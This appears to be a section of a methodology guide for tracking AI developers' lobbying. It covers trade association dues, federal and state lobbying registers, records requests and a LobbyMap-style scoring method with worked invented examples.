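The one-tenth line is a judgement, not a legal threshold. An association that would lose a tenth of its income if a member left has a strong reason to consult that member. Founding a group is weaker evidence of influence than it appears, because a company can help start one and have little say in it ten years later.

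Dissent should count only if the developer names the bill or clause, speaks before the decision, and tells the officials who received the association's letter. Neither a private complaint to the association nor a general statement that members don't always agree helps a legislator who thinks the whole industry is opposed.

Sometimes a developer takes the opposite position from its trade association without mentioning the association. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315, while TechNet objected to its audit requirement. The companies' endorsements are better evidence of what they wanted than TechNet's objection. But if they were paying TechNet at the time, their dues helped fund opposition to a clause they supported. The tracker should show both the endorsements and any dues paid to TechNet.

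The rules also prevent one letter from counting several times. Google had ties to two associations that signed the May letter, but the letter counts once. The CCIA's veto request in June was a new act, so it should have its own entry.

The tracker should record executives' personal political donations separately from company lobbying, and count a donation as company lobbying only if evidence shows that the company directed or reimbursed it. For example, Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI president Greg Brockman helps to fund, made Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, its first target. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Bores lost his June 2026 primary to another sponsor of the act.

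### What dues pay for

None of the letters against the RAISE Act shows how much a developer paid the group that sent it, but US tax law already makes associations estimate how much of their dues goes to lobbying. Under section 162(e) of the Internal Revenue Code, a company can't deduct lobbying costs from its taxable income, including the share of its dues that an association spends on lobbying. Section 6033(e) generally requires a trade association to give members a reasonable estimate of that share when it bills them or collects the dues. An association can instead pay a tax on its lobbying expenditure.

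Only members receive the notice, so the disclosure standard should ask developers to publish the figure in it. If the association pays the tax instead of sending a notice, the developer should ask it for an equivalent estimate. Either way, the developer would also need to ask how much of the lobbying concerned AI, because the tax estimate covers lobbying on all subjects.

Take the imaginary developer from the disclosure form, which paid Association A $400,000 in dues and $250,000 for an AI campaign. Suppose that the association spends 35% of its dues on lobbying, and that a fifth of this lobbying concerns AI:

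- Dues spent on all lobbying: $400,000 × 35% = $140,000.
- Dues spent on AI lobbying: $140,000 × 20% = $28,000.
- Dues spent on AI lobbying plus the campaign payment: $28,000 + $250,000 = $278,000.

The form lists campaign payments separately because a developer that reported only the AI share of its dues would leave out about 90% of what it paid to influence AI policy through the association.

Even an accurate lobbying share will miss some influence. The tax definition excludes litigation and most contact with regulatory agencies, and may also exclude research that an association publishes for general use. For example, the CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the CCIA's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. Members help pay for such work whether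 or not the association classes it as lobbying, so the form should show total dues beside the lobbying share.

### Reviewing an association step by step

A developer should begin its review by listing every group that it, its parent company or its subsidiaries belong to or fund. Subsidiaries matter because a membership may be in their name. The 2023 court filing, for example, lists YouTube rather than Google as a member of NetChoice. The list should also include coalitions without formal members if the developer gives them money or staff time.

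The developer then compares each group's positions with its own, one provision at a time. According to Hodgson and Rembert, companies have asked investors whether to do this work themselves, hire a researcher or ask each association for its positions. Asking the association is the cheapest option, but the association may give a flattering answer. The developer should collect letters and testimony itself and give the association a chance to correct any errors.

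Next, the developer rates each conflict. Three levels are enough:

- **Serious:** the group opposes a provision that the developer has publicly requested, or asks for a veto of a bill containing it.
- **Moderate:** the group wants to narrow or delay such a provision.
- **Minor:** the group stays silent on it, or differs from the developer only in wording.

Companies sometimes answer that an association shares their goal and opposes only a badly written bill. The good-faith test for companies also applies here. The signatories of the May letter proposed industry best practices, safety research, enforcement of existing laws and action against specific misuse. None of these would replace an independent audit, so a developer that had asked for audits should rate the conflict as serious.

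If there is a serious conflict, the developer should first ask the association to change its position or stay neutral. If the association refuses, it could at least note in its letter which members disagree. The May letter already has a similar note, marked by an asterisk beside Neil Chilson's name, stating that he signed for himself and not for the Abundance Institute, where he works. If the association won't add such a note, the developer should write to the same officials itself.

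These steps have to happen quickly. The legislature voted on the RAISE Act only 31 days after the joint letter, and the veto requests came five days after the vote. An annual review would probably have found the conflict too late to do anything about it. A developer should check an association's position within a week of learning about a letter on a major AI bill, and use the annual review to decide whether to remain a member.

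A developer can reasonably leave a group that keeps opposing provisions the developer says are essential. It should first explain what else it gets from membership and why that is or isn't worth the conflict. Hodgson and Rembert found that companies rarely explained this trade-off to investors. Anthropic, for instance, could reasonably give weight to TechNet's support in court, but it should say so if that is why it stays.

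Shell did a review of this kind in 2019, comparing its climate positions with those of 19 industry associations. It found a material conflict with one, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), over the Paris Agreement, carbon pricing and low-carbon technology, and announced that it would not renew its membership for 2020. It found some conflict with nine others, including the American Petroleum Institute, but stayed in them and said it would press for changes. BP also left AFPM in 2020, and the association continued to lobby without either company.

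## Finding evidence that companies do not publish

Shell chose to publish its review. For a developer that publishes nothing comparable, a tracker has to build the record from lobbying registers, legislative files, records requests and the press. Some of these sources show only that a company lobbied, others show which side it took, and a few show the wording it asked for.

### Reading a federal lobbying report

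The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) requires companies with in-house lobbyists to report to Congress for every quarter in which they spend more than $16,000 on lobbying. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is a good one to start with because it is fairly detailed.

| Line of the form | What Anthropic reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 13: spending | Nearly $2 million, according to Axios | How much went on each issue |
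| 15: general issue areas | Seven, including computing, defence, health and labour | How much work each involved |
| 16: specific issues | Twelve numbered bills, a chip export rule, and headings such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight" | Which side Anthropic took and what it wanted changed |
| 17: contacts | The House, the Senate, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments | Which legislators and officials |
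| 18: lobbyists | Seven employees | Who worked on which bill |

Line 16 is less informative than it looks. In one entry, Anthropic lists the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act and describes its interest as "matters related to Artificial Intelligence". According to the Clerk of the House's *Page Two*, the instructions for this part of the form, a company should give the bill's number, its title and a description of the sections that interested it. Anthropic gave the number and title, but its description adds nothing to the title.

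The word "preemption" doesn't appear in the report. Anthropic may have discussed preemption under "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", so a tracker shouldn't treat the word's absence as evidence that Anthropic never raised the subject.

Anthropic broke no rule by leaving out its position on each bill. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, 2025) doesn't list a position among the required contents of a quarterly report. Wechsler (2014), in *Lobbying Subject Disclosure*, argued that lobbyists should have to state their client's position and how the client might benefit. He noted that even Koch Industries, which described its issues in great detail, didn't give its position on any of them.

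Some reports contain much less. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 describes $890,000 of lobbying in a few general terms: artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. It doesn't name any bills. OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the White House that quarter, and in December the White House issued its order against state AI laws. The report doesn't show whether they discussed the order.

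Lobbyists keep filing vague reports partly because no one with the power to punish them checks for vagueness. The two congressional offices that receive the reports can ask for corrections, but only the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia can enforce the law. According to Wechsler, the congressional offices mainly want lobbyists to file on time.

Line 18 can mislead in three ways:

- **Blank job histories.** The form has a space for a lobbyist's past government posts, and Anthropic left it blank for all seven. But a company only has to list these posts when it first names the lobbyist, so a researcher has to find that earlier filing.
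- **Missing executives.** A chief executive who spends less than 20% of his time on lobbying isn't a "lobbyist" under the act. The company includes the cost of his trip to Washington in its total but doesn't name him.
- **Missing outside firms.** Lobbying firms file their own reports. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid registered in December 2025 for a client called "Anthropic, PBC", while the company itself files as "Anthropic". A researcher therefore has to search by client as well as by registrant, and under every version of the name.

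Outside firms' reports sometimes contain better details. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* covers an older engagement in which two lobbyists listed four bills. One was Senator Martin Heinrich's CREATE AI Act, and one of the lobbyists, Tony Samp, had been Heinrich's senior policy adviser. That may explain why OpenAI wanted Samp's help, but it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted done with the bill.

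### What companies spend, and why the totals mislead

Companies had to file their reports for July to September by 20 October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the totals for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's. The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). A dash marks a total that a tracker would need to take from the register itself.

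| Federal lobbying, 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | – |
| Microsoft | – | $2.69 million | – |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

These totals cover every federal issue, so they don't show that Meta spends almost three times as much as Anthropic on AI lobbying. In the first quarter Meta also lobbied on privacy, encryption, cross-border data flows and children's online safety, while Microsoft's subjects included tax, digital trade and software patents. If all of Anthropic's third-quarter spending concerned AI, Meta outspent it on AI only if AI made up more than about 36% of Meta's total ($2.11 million ÷ $5.9 million). Companies don't have to divide their spending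 by issue, so nobody outside Meta can work out AI's share of its total.

Even Anthropic's total doesn't measure how much it spent lobbying on safety rules. The subjects it lobbied on in the second quarter included defence procurement, energy infrastructure and health care, and most of the money could have gone to any one of these.

Industry-wide counts of "AI lobbying" don't solve the problem. Bloomberg Government found that outside firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. It searched their reports for terms such as "machine learning" and "self-driving", and counted the full fee even when a report also covered other subjects, which overstates the AI work. It also left out reports that companies filed for themselves, so it missed their in-house lobbying. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted people instead, and found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a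 quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025. That shows how widely interest in AI has spread, but a lobbyist who listed AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else.

Combining companies' spending is also difficult. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, but their own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a tax-law definition of lobbying, while the other two used the LDA's. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't change the sum of their reported figures. POGO may have also added the outside firms' reports, which would count some money twice because a company's total must already include what it pays those firms.

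The total must also include the lobbying share of a company's trade association dues. Anthropic's total would include part of anything it paid TechNet that quarter, but the amount would not be listed separately. The LDA definition excludes the cost of advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. A company that uses the tax definition must include those advertisements and its lobbying of state officials. A tracker should always record which box the company ticked on line 14, because it shows which definition the company used.

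None of these figures shows what the money was for. Anthropic's payments to Public First Action are a counterexample to the claim Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight. A tracker should publish spending next to the alignment score but not use it to calculate the score. A sudden rise in spending is still a good reason to look for letters and meetings from that quarter.

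### Registers and files that show a position

The LDA does not require lobbyists to declare a position on each bill they work on, but Colorado, Iowa and Massachusetts do. None of the three main state laws on frontier AI came from these states, but their registers can still show how a developer labels its position when it has to declare one.

California's lobbying reports list bill numbers but not companies' positions, so the better source is the analysis that committee staff write before each hearing. It explains the bill, summarises the arguments for and against, and usually ends with a list of the organisations that registered support or opposition. These lists can include qualified positions such as "oppose unless amended", which was Google's position on SB 1047. Each analysis covers the version of the bill before that committee, and its list may omit a company that wrote too late or lobbied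 only by telephone. Researchers should read every analysis, because an amendment may have satisfied a company whose name disappears between hearings. They should also ask the committee for each company's position letter.

In Illinois, people file witness slips before a committee hearing, marking themselves as proponents, opponents or without a position, and naming whom they represent. Slips are quick to search and tied to a particular hearing, but they are voluntary, and an employee may name a company on a slip without having the authority to speak for it. A researcher should check the person's job before recording the slip as a company position.

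The European Union's Transparency Register covers organisations that lobby the EU's institutions. Each entry lists the organisation's lobbying budget as a range, the laws it tracks, its memberships and its meetings with senior Commission officials, but not its position on each law. The register is most useful for finding out whom a company met and when, which a researcher needs to know before requesting the papers from a meeting.

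Germany goes further and has required lobbyists since March 2024 to identify the specific federal proposals they try to influence and upload the main position papers they give to the parliament or government. The register therefore publishes a registered AI developer's main position papers, but not arguments the developer makes only in conversation. If the developer works through a German trade association, its argument may appear in the association's entry, so both entries need checking.

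| Source | Shows the side taken? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US federal LDA reports | No | Positions, named officials and spending by issue |
| Colorado, Iowa and Massachusetts registers | Yes | Reasons and proposed wording |
| California committee analyses | Usually | Late or unwritten lobbying |
| Illinois witness slips | Yes, if somebody files one | Silent companies; the filer's authority |
| EU Transparency Register | No | Positions and exact spending |
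| German lobby register | Often, in the uploaded papers | Arguments made only in conversation |

Lobbying registers also omit most election spending. In January 2026, OpenAI filed a campaign statement in California that connects it to a committee it sponsors, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition (OpenAI, 2026). The statement is strong evidence of the connection because OpenAI's representative certified it under penalty of perjury. A researcher who searched only the lobbying registers would miss the filing.

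### Consultations, testimony and records requests

Government agencies often invite written comments before they make a rule or plan, and many publish the replies. These are useful because a company has to set out its arguments under its own name. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in return for cooperation with the US government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). The proposal was a reply to a White House consultation on its AI plan, and it shows far more about OpenAI's view of state laws than any of the company's quarterly lobbying reports. But because companies know these replies are public, they may make milder requests in them than they do in person.

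Testimony has the same weakness, though legislators can ask questions that the company would rather avoid. Researchers should check the recording and any written answers the witness sends later, as well as the prepared statement. The written answers can be more precise than the spoken testimony, but legislatures may not publish them until months after the hearing, when reporters have lost interest.

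Researchers can use records requests to obtain documents that neither side meant to publish. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers agencies but not Congress, so it can produce a developer's email to the Commerce Department but not its letter to a senator. A researcher has to ask the senator for that letter. State records laws differ, and many cover the governor's office.

New York's bill jacket is a better source for the RAISE Act. The governor's staff compile this file when she acts on a bill, and it includes letters urging her to sign or veto it. Because so much lobbying on the RAISE Act took place after the legislature voted, its bill jacket should be one of the first files a tracker's staff request.

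A narrow request usually works best. Asking for "all records about AI" tends to cause delay, while an office can search for "letters, emails and attachments from OpenAI about Senate Bill 6953 between 12 June and 20 December 2025". Officials may black out trade secrets or consult the company before releasing anything. If an office refuses, the researcher can sometimes learn from the refusal letter that a document exists, and then ask the company for it by name.

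### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act shows how much a records request can reveal. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper on the draft law. The company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, wasn't a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also objected to a proposed amendment that could have classed systems like ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E as high-risk because they produce realistic text and images.

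TIME magazine obtained the paper from the European Commission through freedom of information requests and made it public in June 2023. By then Altman was touring world capitals and calling for AI regulation. The European Parliament had voted on its version of the act a few days earlier.

The paper showed which provisions of the act OpenAI wanted changed and why, while an entry in the Transparency Register could have shown only that the company was interested in the act. OpenAI's argument had some merit, since a law can reasonably regulate a dangerous use instead of the general tool behind it. The Parliament did leave general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, but larger companies had also asked for this, so the paper doesn't prove that OpenAI changed the law.

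A tracker also needs to date lobbying correctly. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet places this lobbying in 2023, when the article was published, but OpenAI wrote the paper in 2022. Altman testified to the Senate in favour of independent audits eight months after OpenAI sent the paper, so a tracker can't judge the paper against his testimony, but it could judge OpenAI against it if the company made the same argument after he testified.

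### Ranking the evidence

A tracker will collect evidence of widely varying quality, so readers should be able to see what kind supports each entry. The ranking below orders the kinds of evidence by how reliably they show a company's position. The scoring method will turn the ranks into numerical weights.

| Rank | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signed letter, submission or proposed amendment | The company may have asked for something else in private |
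| 2 | Recorded testimony by an authorised representative | Spoken answers can be loose |
| 3 | Position in an official register or committee analysis | A label gives no reasons and may be out of date |
| 4 | An official's minutes or notes of a meeting | The writer may have summarised badly |
| 5 | A named participant's account | Memory and self-interest |
| 6 | Press report based on several unnamed people | Readers can't check who they are or what they want |
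| 7 | Press report or tip based on one anonymous person | Nobody else has confirmed it |

LDA reports aren't in the table, because they don't show a company's side.

Leaked documents can move up the table. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have started near the bottom as an anonymous leak, but it became a rank 1 document when Cimino confirmed it. Before a company confirms a leak, a researcher can look for the recipient's copy, check the file's properties and compare its wording with the company's published proposals.

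The tracker should record how reliable the evidence is separately from how strong a position it shows, because highly ranked evidence can show a weak position. A signed letter that calls a bill "a step in the right direction" is reliable evidence of lukewarm support, while a single anonymous source might describe a determined effort to defeat the same bill. If the tracker didn't separate reliability from strength, the letter could outweigh the anonymous account.

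### Dating, archiving and corroboration

Each evidence item needs three dates: when the company acted, when the evidence became public and when the researcher saved it. For OpenAI's white paper, the first two are September 2022 and June 2023. When only the month is known, the entry should omit the day. Researchers can usually identify which version of a bill the evidence concerns by matching the first date to the legislature's list of amendments.

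Researchers should save a complete copy of every document on the day they find it, not just a link, and submit the page to a public web archive. Companies rewrite their policy pages, and federal law requires Congress to keep lobbying reports for only six years after filing. Companies can also amend their reports, so the tracker should keep both versions and note what changed. If somebody might later accuse the tracker of altering a file, the tracker can publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

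Items at ranks 1 to 3 can support an entry on their own if the researcher has seen the original or official record. Items at ranks 4 to 6 need one independent source. A rank 7 item should never support an entry alone, but a researcher can use it to identify which document to request.

Articles that repeat one another do not count as independent sources. Exame took its third-quarter figures from The Verge, which took them from the federal reports. A researcher who cited all three would have only one source for the figures, and it would be better to cite the reports directly. This problem is harder to notice when sources are anonymous, because two newspapers may have spoken to the same congressional aide.

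### A search checklist for one company and one bill

Google's position on Illinois's SB 315 is a good test case because the Future of Life Institute recorded only the CCIA's position. The same steps work for other companies and bills, using the relevant state's offices instead of Illinois's.

| Step | Where to look | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the names | Google LLC, Google Client Services, Google Cloud, Alphabet and Google DeepMind | Every name used in later searches |
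| 2. List the versions | The bill's page on the Illinois legislature's website | The date of each amendment, vote and signature |
| 3. Check declared positions | Witness slips for every committee hearing | The filer, whom the filer represents, and the position |
| 4. Check testimony | Hearing recordings and written statements | The exact words and the time in the recording |
| 5. Find the lobbyists | The Illinois lobbying register | Google's employees and outside firms |
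| 6. Ask the recipients | The bill's sponsors and committee staff | Letters and requested amendments |
| 7. Request records | The governor's office and the state's emergency management agency | Correspondence with Google and its lobbyists |
| 8. Check associations | Letters from the CCIA, TechNet and other groups | Google's membership and role on the date of each letter |
| 9. Check public statements | Google's policy pages and its executives' interviews and posts | Any position on the bill or its audit clause |
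| 10. Check federal activity | LDA reports filed by Google and its outside firms | Lobbying on preemption, which could displace the Illinois law |
| 11. Search the press | National and Illinois news outlets | Leads to original documents, and accounts by named people |
| 12. Ask Google | Its public policy office | The question, the date and the reply, if there is one |

Researchers should repeat steps 3 to 6 after each amendment, because Google may have objected to the first version and accepted the last. They should also log every search, including those that found nothing. An entry such as "No witness slip from Google in the records of four hearings, checked on 3 December" is more useful than a blank cell, and the tracker's rules for missing evidence depend on knowing where researchers looked.

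## Turning evidence into scores

A tracker's staff need a consistent way to score the letters, testimony and register entries they collect for each company. The most developed method comes from LobbyMap, InfluenceMap's database of climate lobbying scores for 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations. InfluenceMap's analysts score individual pieces of evidence and combine the scores with a formula. A tracker of AI developers can do the same on a much smaller scale.

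### How LobbyMap scores a company

InfluenceMap sorts the evidence on each company into a grid. The 13 rows are issues: four general ones (such as the need for climate regulation), seven specific policies (such as carbon taxes), and two on the company's own transparency. The seven columns are types of source: the company's websites, its social media, its answers to a questionnaire from the disclosure group CDP, its submissions to governments, press reports, its top managers' statements, and its financial disclosures. An analyst puts each item in the matching cell, quotes the relevant passage, explains the score in a short comment, and saves a dated copy.

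The analyst compares the item with the findings of the UN's climate science panel, or with a specific government proposal if the item concerns one, and scores it from -2 to +2. Strong support, or a request to make the policy stronger, gets +2. General support gets +1, and an unclear position gets 0. Support with conditions that would weaken the policy gets -1, and outright opposition gets -2.

Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, print coded passages from a dataset they built with InfluenceMap. Three of them are useful for AI:

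- The coal company Peabody supported a federal emissions rule and got -2, presumably because it wanted the rule to replace the more demanding Clean Power Plan. By the same logic, support for a weak federal AI law that displaces stronger state laws can count as opposition.
- A group of employers supported part of a North Carolina energy bill and asked legislators to improve another part. They got +2, so asking for amendments doesn't have to cost a company points.
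- One company warned that the window to avert catastrophic climate change was closing and called for urgent action from governments and businesses. On whether it wanted regulation, it got 0. A developer's warnings about catastrophic AI risk would likewise earn nothing until it supported a rule.

InfluenceMap then calculates a score for each cell, giving more weight to recent and important items. It collects evidence going back five years but gives little weight to anything older than three. It then combines the cells into an organisation score, which runs from 0 for full opposition to 100 for full support. Among the sources, submissions to governments and top managers' statements carry the most weight, and specific policies carry more than general statements. If a cell is empty, InfluenceMap splits its weight equally among the other cells in that row, so a gap in one source doesn't help or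 hurt the company.

The relationship score covers lobbying by the company's trade associations. InfluenceMap scores each association as it would a company, then rates the association's political influence and the strength of its tie to the company, each out of 10. In an example on an older InfluenceMap page, six associations with scores ranging from 10% to 90% produce a relationship score of 48%. Weighting each association's score by the product of its two ratings gives 48.5%, so that is probably the formula.

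The older page combines the two scores as follows:

Overall rating = (1 - W) × organisation score + W × relationship score

W is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the number and strength of the company's ties to associations and on how influential those associations are. InfluenceMap doesn't spell out how it calculates W, so outsiders can't reproduce a company's overall rating from its two scores.

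The overall rating places the company in one of 16 bands. Each band from A+ (95 to 100) down to E- (25 to 30) is five points wide, and everything below 25 is an F. InfluenceMap treats a B or better as broad support for climate policy that fits the science, and a D or worse as increasingly obstructive. The F band covers a quarter of the scale, so a very hostile company could improve a lot without changing its grade.

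A separate number, engagement intensity, measures how much a company lobbies, whichever side it takes. InfluenceMap adds up the intensity of the items instead of averaging their codes. A score above 12 means active engagement, and one above 25 means highly active or strategic engagement. InfluenceMap doesn't publish an organisation score if engagement intensity is below 5. Engagement intensity distinguishes a company that fights hard for some policies and against others from one that has made a few vague statements, when both have an organisation score of 50.

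The Future of Life Institute's panel grades a whole domain at once, whereas LobbyMap codes each item of evidence separately. A company that dislikes its LobbyMap score can therefore find the item responsible, read the quotation and dispute the code. A panel, however, can more easily take account of an act that doesn't fit a five-point scale. The older version of LobbyMap handled such acts by adding a red cell for extreme obstruction or a blue cell for exceptional support, and the current version uses flags and stars. An AI tracker could flag a company that drafts its own bill, for example, since a single code would hide how unusual that is.

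### Scoring an AI developer step by step

An AI tracker doesn't need a 91-cell grid for five companies. It can use the provisions of AI bills as its issues and treat the type of source as part of each item's reliability. The calculation has six steps:

1. Match the evidence item to a provision, such as an audit clause, and to the benchmark that applied on that date.
2. Code the item from -2 (opposes the benchmark) to +2 (supports it).
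3. Multiply the item's reliability by its importance to get its weight.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the codes for each provision, then average the provisions equally.
5. Convert the result to a score out of 100 with the formula 50 + 25 × average. This is the direct score.
6. Score the company's associations in the same way and combine the two results.

For a benchmark that favours independent audits, the codes would work like this:

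| Code | What the company does about a bill's audit clause |
|---|---|
| +2 | Asks legislators to keep the clause or strengthen it |
| +1 | Supports independent audits in general terms |
| 0 | Discusses audits without taking a side, or asks for a change whose effect is unclear |
| -1 | Accepts the clause only with changes that would weaken it, such as a long delay |
| -2 | Asks legislators to delete the clause, or asks for a veto of the bill |

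A registered label such as "oppose unless amended" gets a code only for the provisions that the company asked to change.

The seven ranks of evidence can have reliability scores of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, from a signed letter down to a single anonymous tip. Importance scores run from 1 to 3. A request to officials who can still act on it gets 3 if it is detailed and 2 if it is less specific. A general public statement gets 1, as does anything the company sends after the decision. Meta's praise for SB 53 after the legislature had passed it would get 1.

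If scores are averaged by provision first, a company can't bury one hostile letter about liability under ten friendly ones about whistleblowers. LobbyMap's cells have a similar effect.

The conversion formula turns an average of -2 into 0, an average of 0 into 50 and an average of +2 into 100. The choice of formula affects the score a lot. In an example on the older page, InfluenceMap adds up a company's codes to get 71 and divides by the maximum of 186, which gives 38%. The same codes average about 0.76 per cell, which the conversion formula turns into 69. The company is mildly supportive, so 69 describes it better. It also fits InfluenceMap's current scale, on which 0 means full opposition, although InfluenceMap doesn't publish its current conversion.

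A tracker that scores companies against their own statements also has to avoid circular scoring. LobbyMap gives top managers' statements a high weight, which works because its benchmarks come from outside the company. If an AI tracker entered a chief executive's speech in the register of stated positions and also coded it as lobbying, the company would earn +2 because the speech matched itself. An item that establishes a position therefore shouldn't count as evidence of agreement with that position, though it can still count towards the score against an outside standard.

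### A worked example

Suppose a developer has publicly called for independent audits. The tracker has two pieces of evidence about how the developer lobbied on a bill's audit clause. The first is a signed letter in which the developer asks a committee to keep the clause and proposes stronger wording. The second is a named legislator's account, confirmed by another person, of a meeting where the developer asked for a later start date.

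| Invented item | Code | Reliability × importance | Weight | Code × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed letter | +2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | +6 |
| Legislator's account | -1 | 0.5 × 2 | 1 | -1 |
| Total | | | 4 | +5 |

The weighted average is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, so the direct score is 50 + 25 × 1.25 = 81.25.

The developer also belongs to one trade association, which asked the governor to veto the bill. That item gets -2, so the association score is 0. The overall alignment score is:

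(1 - w) × direct score + w × association score

The value of w should depend on the developer's tie to the association when the association acted. Reasonable values are 0.5 if the developer paid for the campaign, 0.3 if it held a board seat, helped run an association it had founded, or supplied a tenth of the association's income, and 0.1 if it was an ordinary member. If the developer publicly dissented on the clause, w is 0. If a developer has ties to several associations, the same numbers can be used to weight the associations against one another, and the strongest tie sets w.

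| Invented developer's tie | w | Calculation | Overall score | LobbyMap band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | 0.3 | 0.7 × 81.25 + 0.3 × 0 | 56.9 | C- |
| Ordinary member | 0.1 | 0.9 × 81.25 + 0.1 × 0 | 73.1 | B- |

Tying w to the relationship lets the overall score reflect the strength of a developer's tie to an association. When a developer has only one association, the strength of that tie cancels out of the association average, so a board member and an ordinary member would both get 0 for associations and, with a fixed w, the same overall score. InfluenceMap avoids this by letting W vary, but readers can't check how it varies.

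The two overall scores differ by more than 16 points, although the developer and its association did the same things in both cases. The choice of w can also change a ranking. A second invented developer with a direct score of 60 and no association lobbying on the bill would get 60 overall. It would rank above the first developer at w = 0.3 and below it at w = 0.1. The order would switch at about w = 0.26, and the evidence doesn't show whether a board seat should get a weight of 0.25 or 0.3.

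A tracker should therefore publish its weights before it scores anyone, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing them to favour a company. It should also publish the direct and association scores next to the overall one, along with every item's code and weight, so that a reader who prefers a different w can recalculate the result in a spreadsheet. If a small change in w reverses the order of two companies, the tracker should report them as tied.

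An AI tracker can report engagement intensity much more simply than LobbyMap does, by printing the number of items and their total weight beside each score. For the invented developer this would read "81.25, from two items with a total weight of 4", and most readers would rightly treat the score with caution. The tracker should also score each year separately. LobbyMap blends several years, which suits companies whose views change slowly, but doing so here would combine OpenAI's 2025 opposition to SB 53 with its 2026 request to strengthen the law, and the resulting score would not describe its position in either year.

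### A separate score for disclosure

The disclosure score needs no judgement about policy, so it can be a simple checklist. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Policy Engagement Disclosure Scorecards* take their criteria from the Global Standard's 14 indicators. The AI score can use the eight fields of the disclosure form as its criteria.

| Field | Points | What the invented developer publishes | Its score |
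|---|---|---|---|
| Bill positions | 20 | Every position, with dates and versions | 20 |
| Letters and submissions | 20 | Letters, but not the amendments attached to them | 10 |
| Spending by jurisdiction and issue | 10 | Spending by jurisdiction only | 5 |
| Lobbyists and firms | 10 | A complete list | 10 |
| Memberships and payments | 15 | Payments, but not its board seats | 7.5 |
| Advocacy and election groups | 10 | A complete list | 10 |
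| Responsible executive and board committee | 5 | The executive only | 2.5 |
| Annual alignment review | 10 | Nothing | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 65 |

An accurate entry that lacks one required part gets half the points, and an entry that lacks more than one gets none. Bill positions and letters make up 40 of the 100 points because that information is the hardest for outsiders to get any other way. Smaller developers are required to fill in only three fields, which are worth 50 points in all, so the tracker would double their total.

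The tracker's staff check a developer's entries against their own evidence before awarding any points. A developer that omits its position on a major bill and does not correct the omission loses all 20 points for that field.

The two scores shouldn't be added, partly because the same event can move them in opposite directions. Suppose the invented developer publishes its missing amendments, and one of them would have deleted the audit clause. The disclosure score rises by 10 points to 75. But the amendment also adds a third item to the tracker, with a code of -2 and a weight of 3, so the weighted average falls to -1 ÷ 7 and the direct score drops from 81.25 to about 46. Adding the scores would make the developer look worse overall for being honest. With separate scores, readers can see that it became more open and that its lobbying was less consistent than it had seemed. The tracker should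 also mark which items the company itself disclosed, since a company that publishes damaging evidence deserves some credit.

For Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition, InfluenceMap (2023) keeps the scores apart by using three indicators: what a company lobbies for, how accurately it reports its lobbying, and how well it reviews that lobbying for conflicts. InfluenceMap's *Climate Policy Engagement and CA100+ Target Companies* reports that the coalition's target companies performed poorly on all three. LobbyMap separates the scores less strictly, because two of the grid's 13 issues concern transparency and so appear to affect the organisation score. An AI tracker should leave disclosure out of the alignment calculation altogether.

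### When coders disagree

InfluenceMap designed its system to give identical results no matter who does the scoring, but it isn't clear that anyone has tested whether it does. In 2023, Morio and Manning turned more than 10,000 LobbyMap documents into a test for language software in *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*. They noted that the data came without a study of how often experts would choose the same code.

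Small coding disagreements change a score more when there are few items. If a second coder gave the invented developer's letter +1 instead of +2, the developer's direct score would fall from 81.25 to 62.5. If the coder instead changed the legislator's account from -1 to -2, the score would fall only to 75, because that item has less weight.

LobbyMap's analysts handle over 30,000 items a year, and coding all of them twice would be expensive. An AI tracker might have a few hundred, so two people can code every item independently, and a third can settle the disagreements. The tracker should publish both original codes and the final one, because an item that two careful readers coded differently is probably ambiguous, and the company will want to know that.

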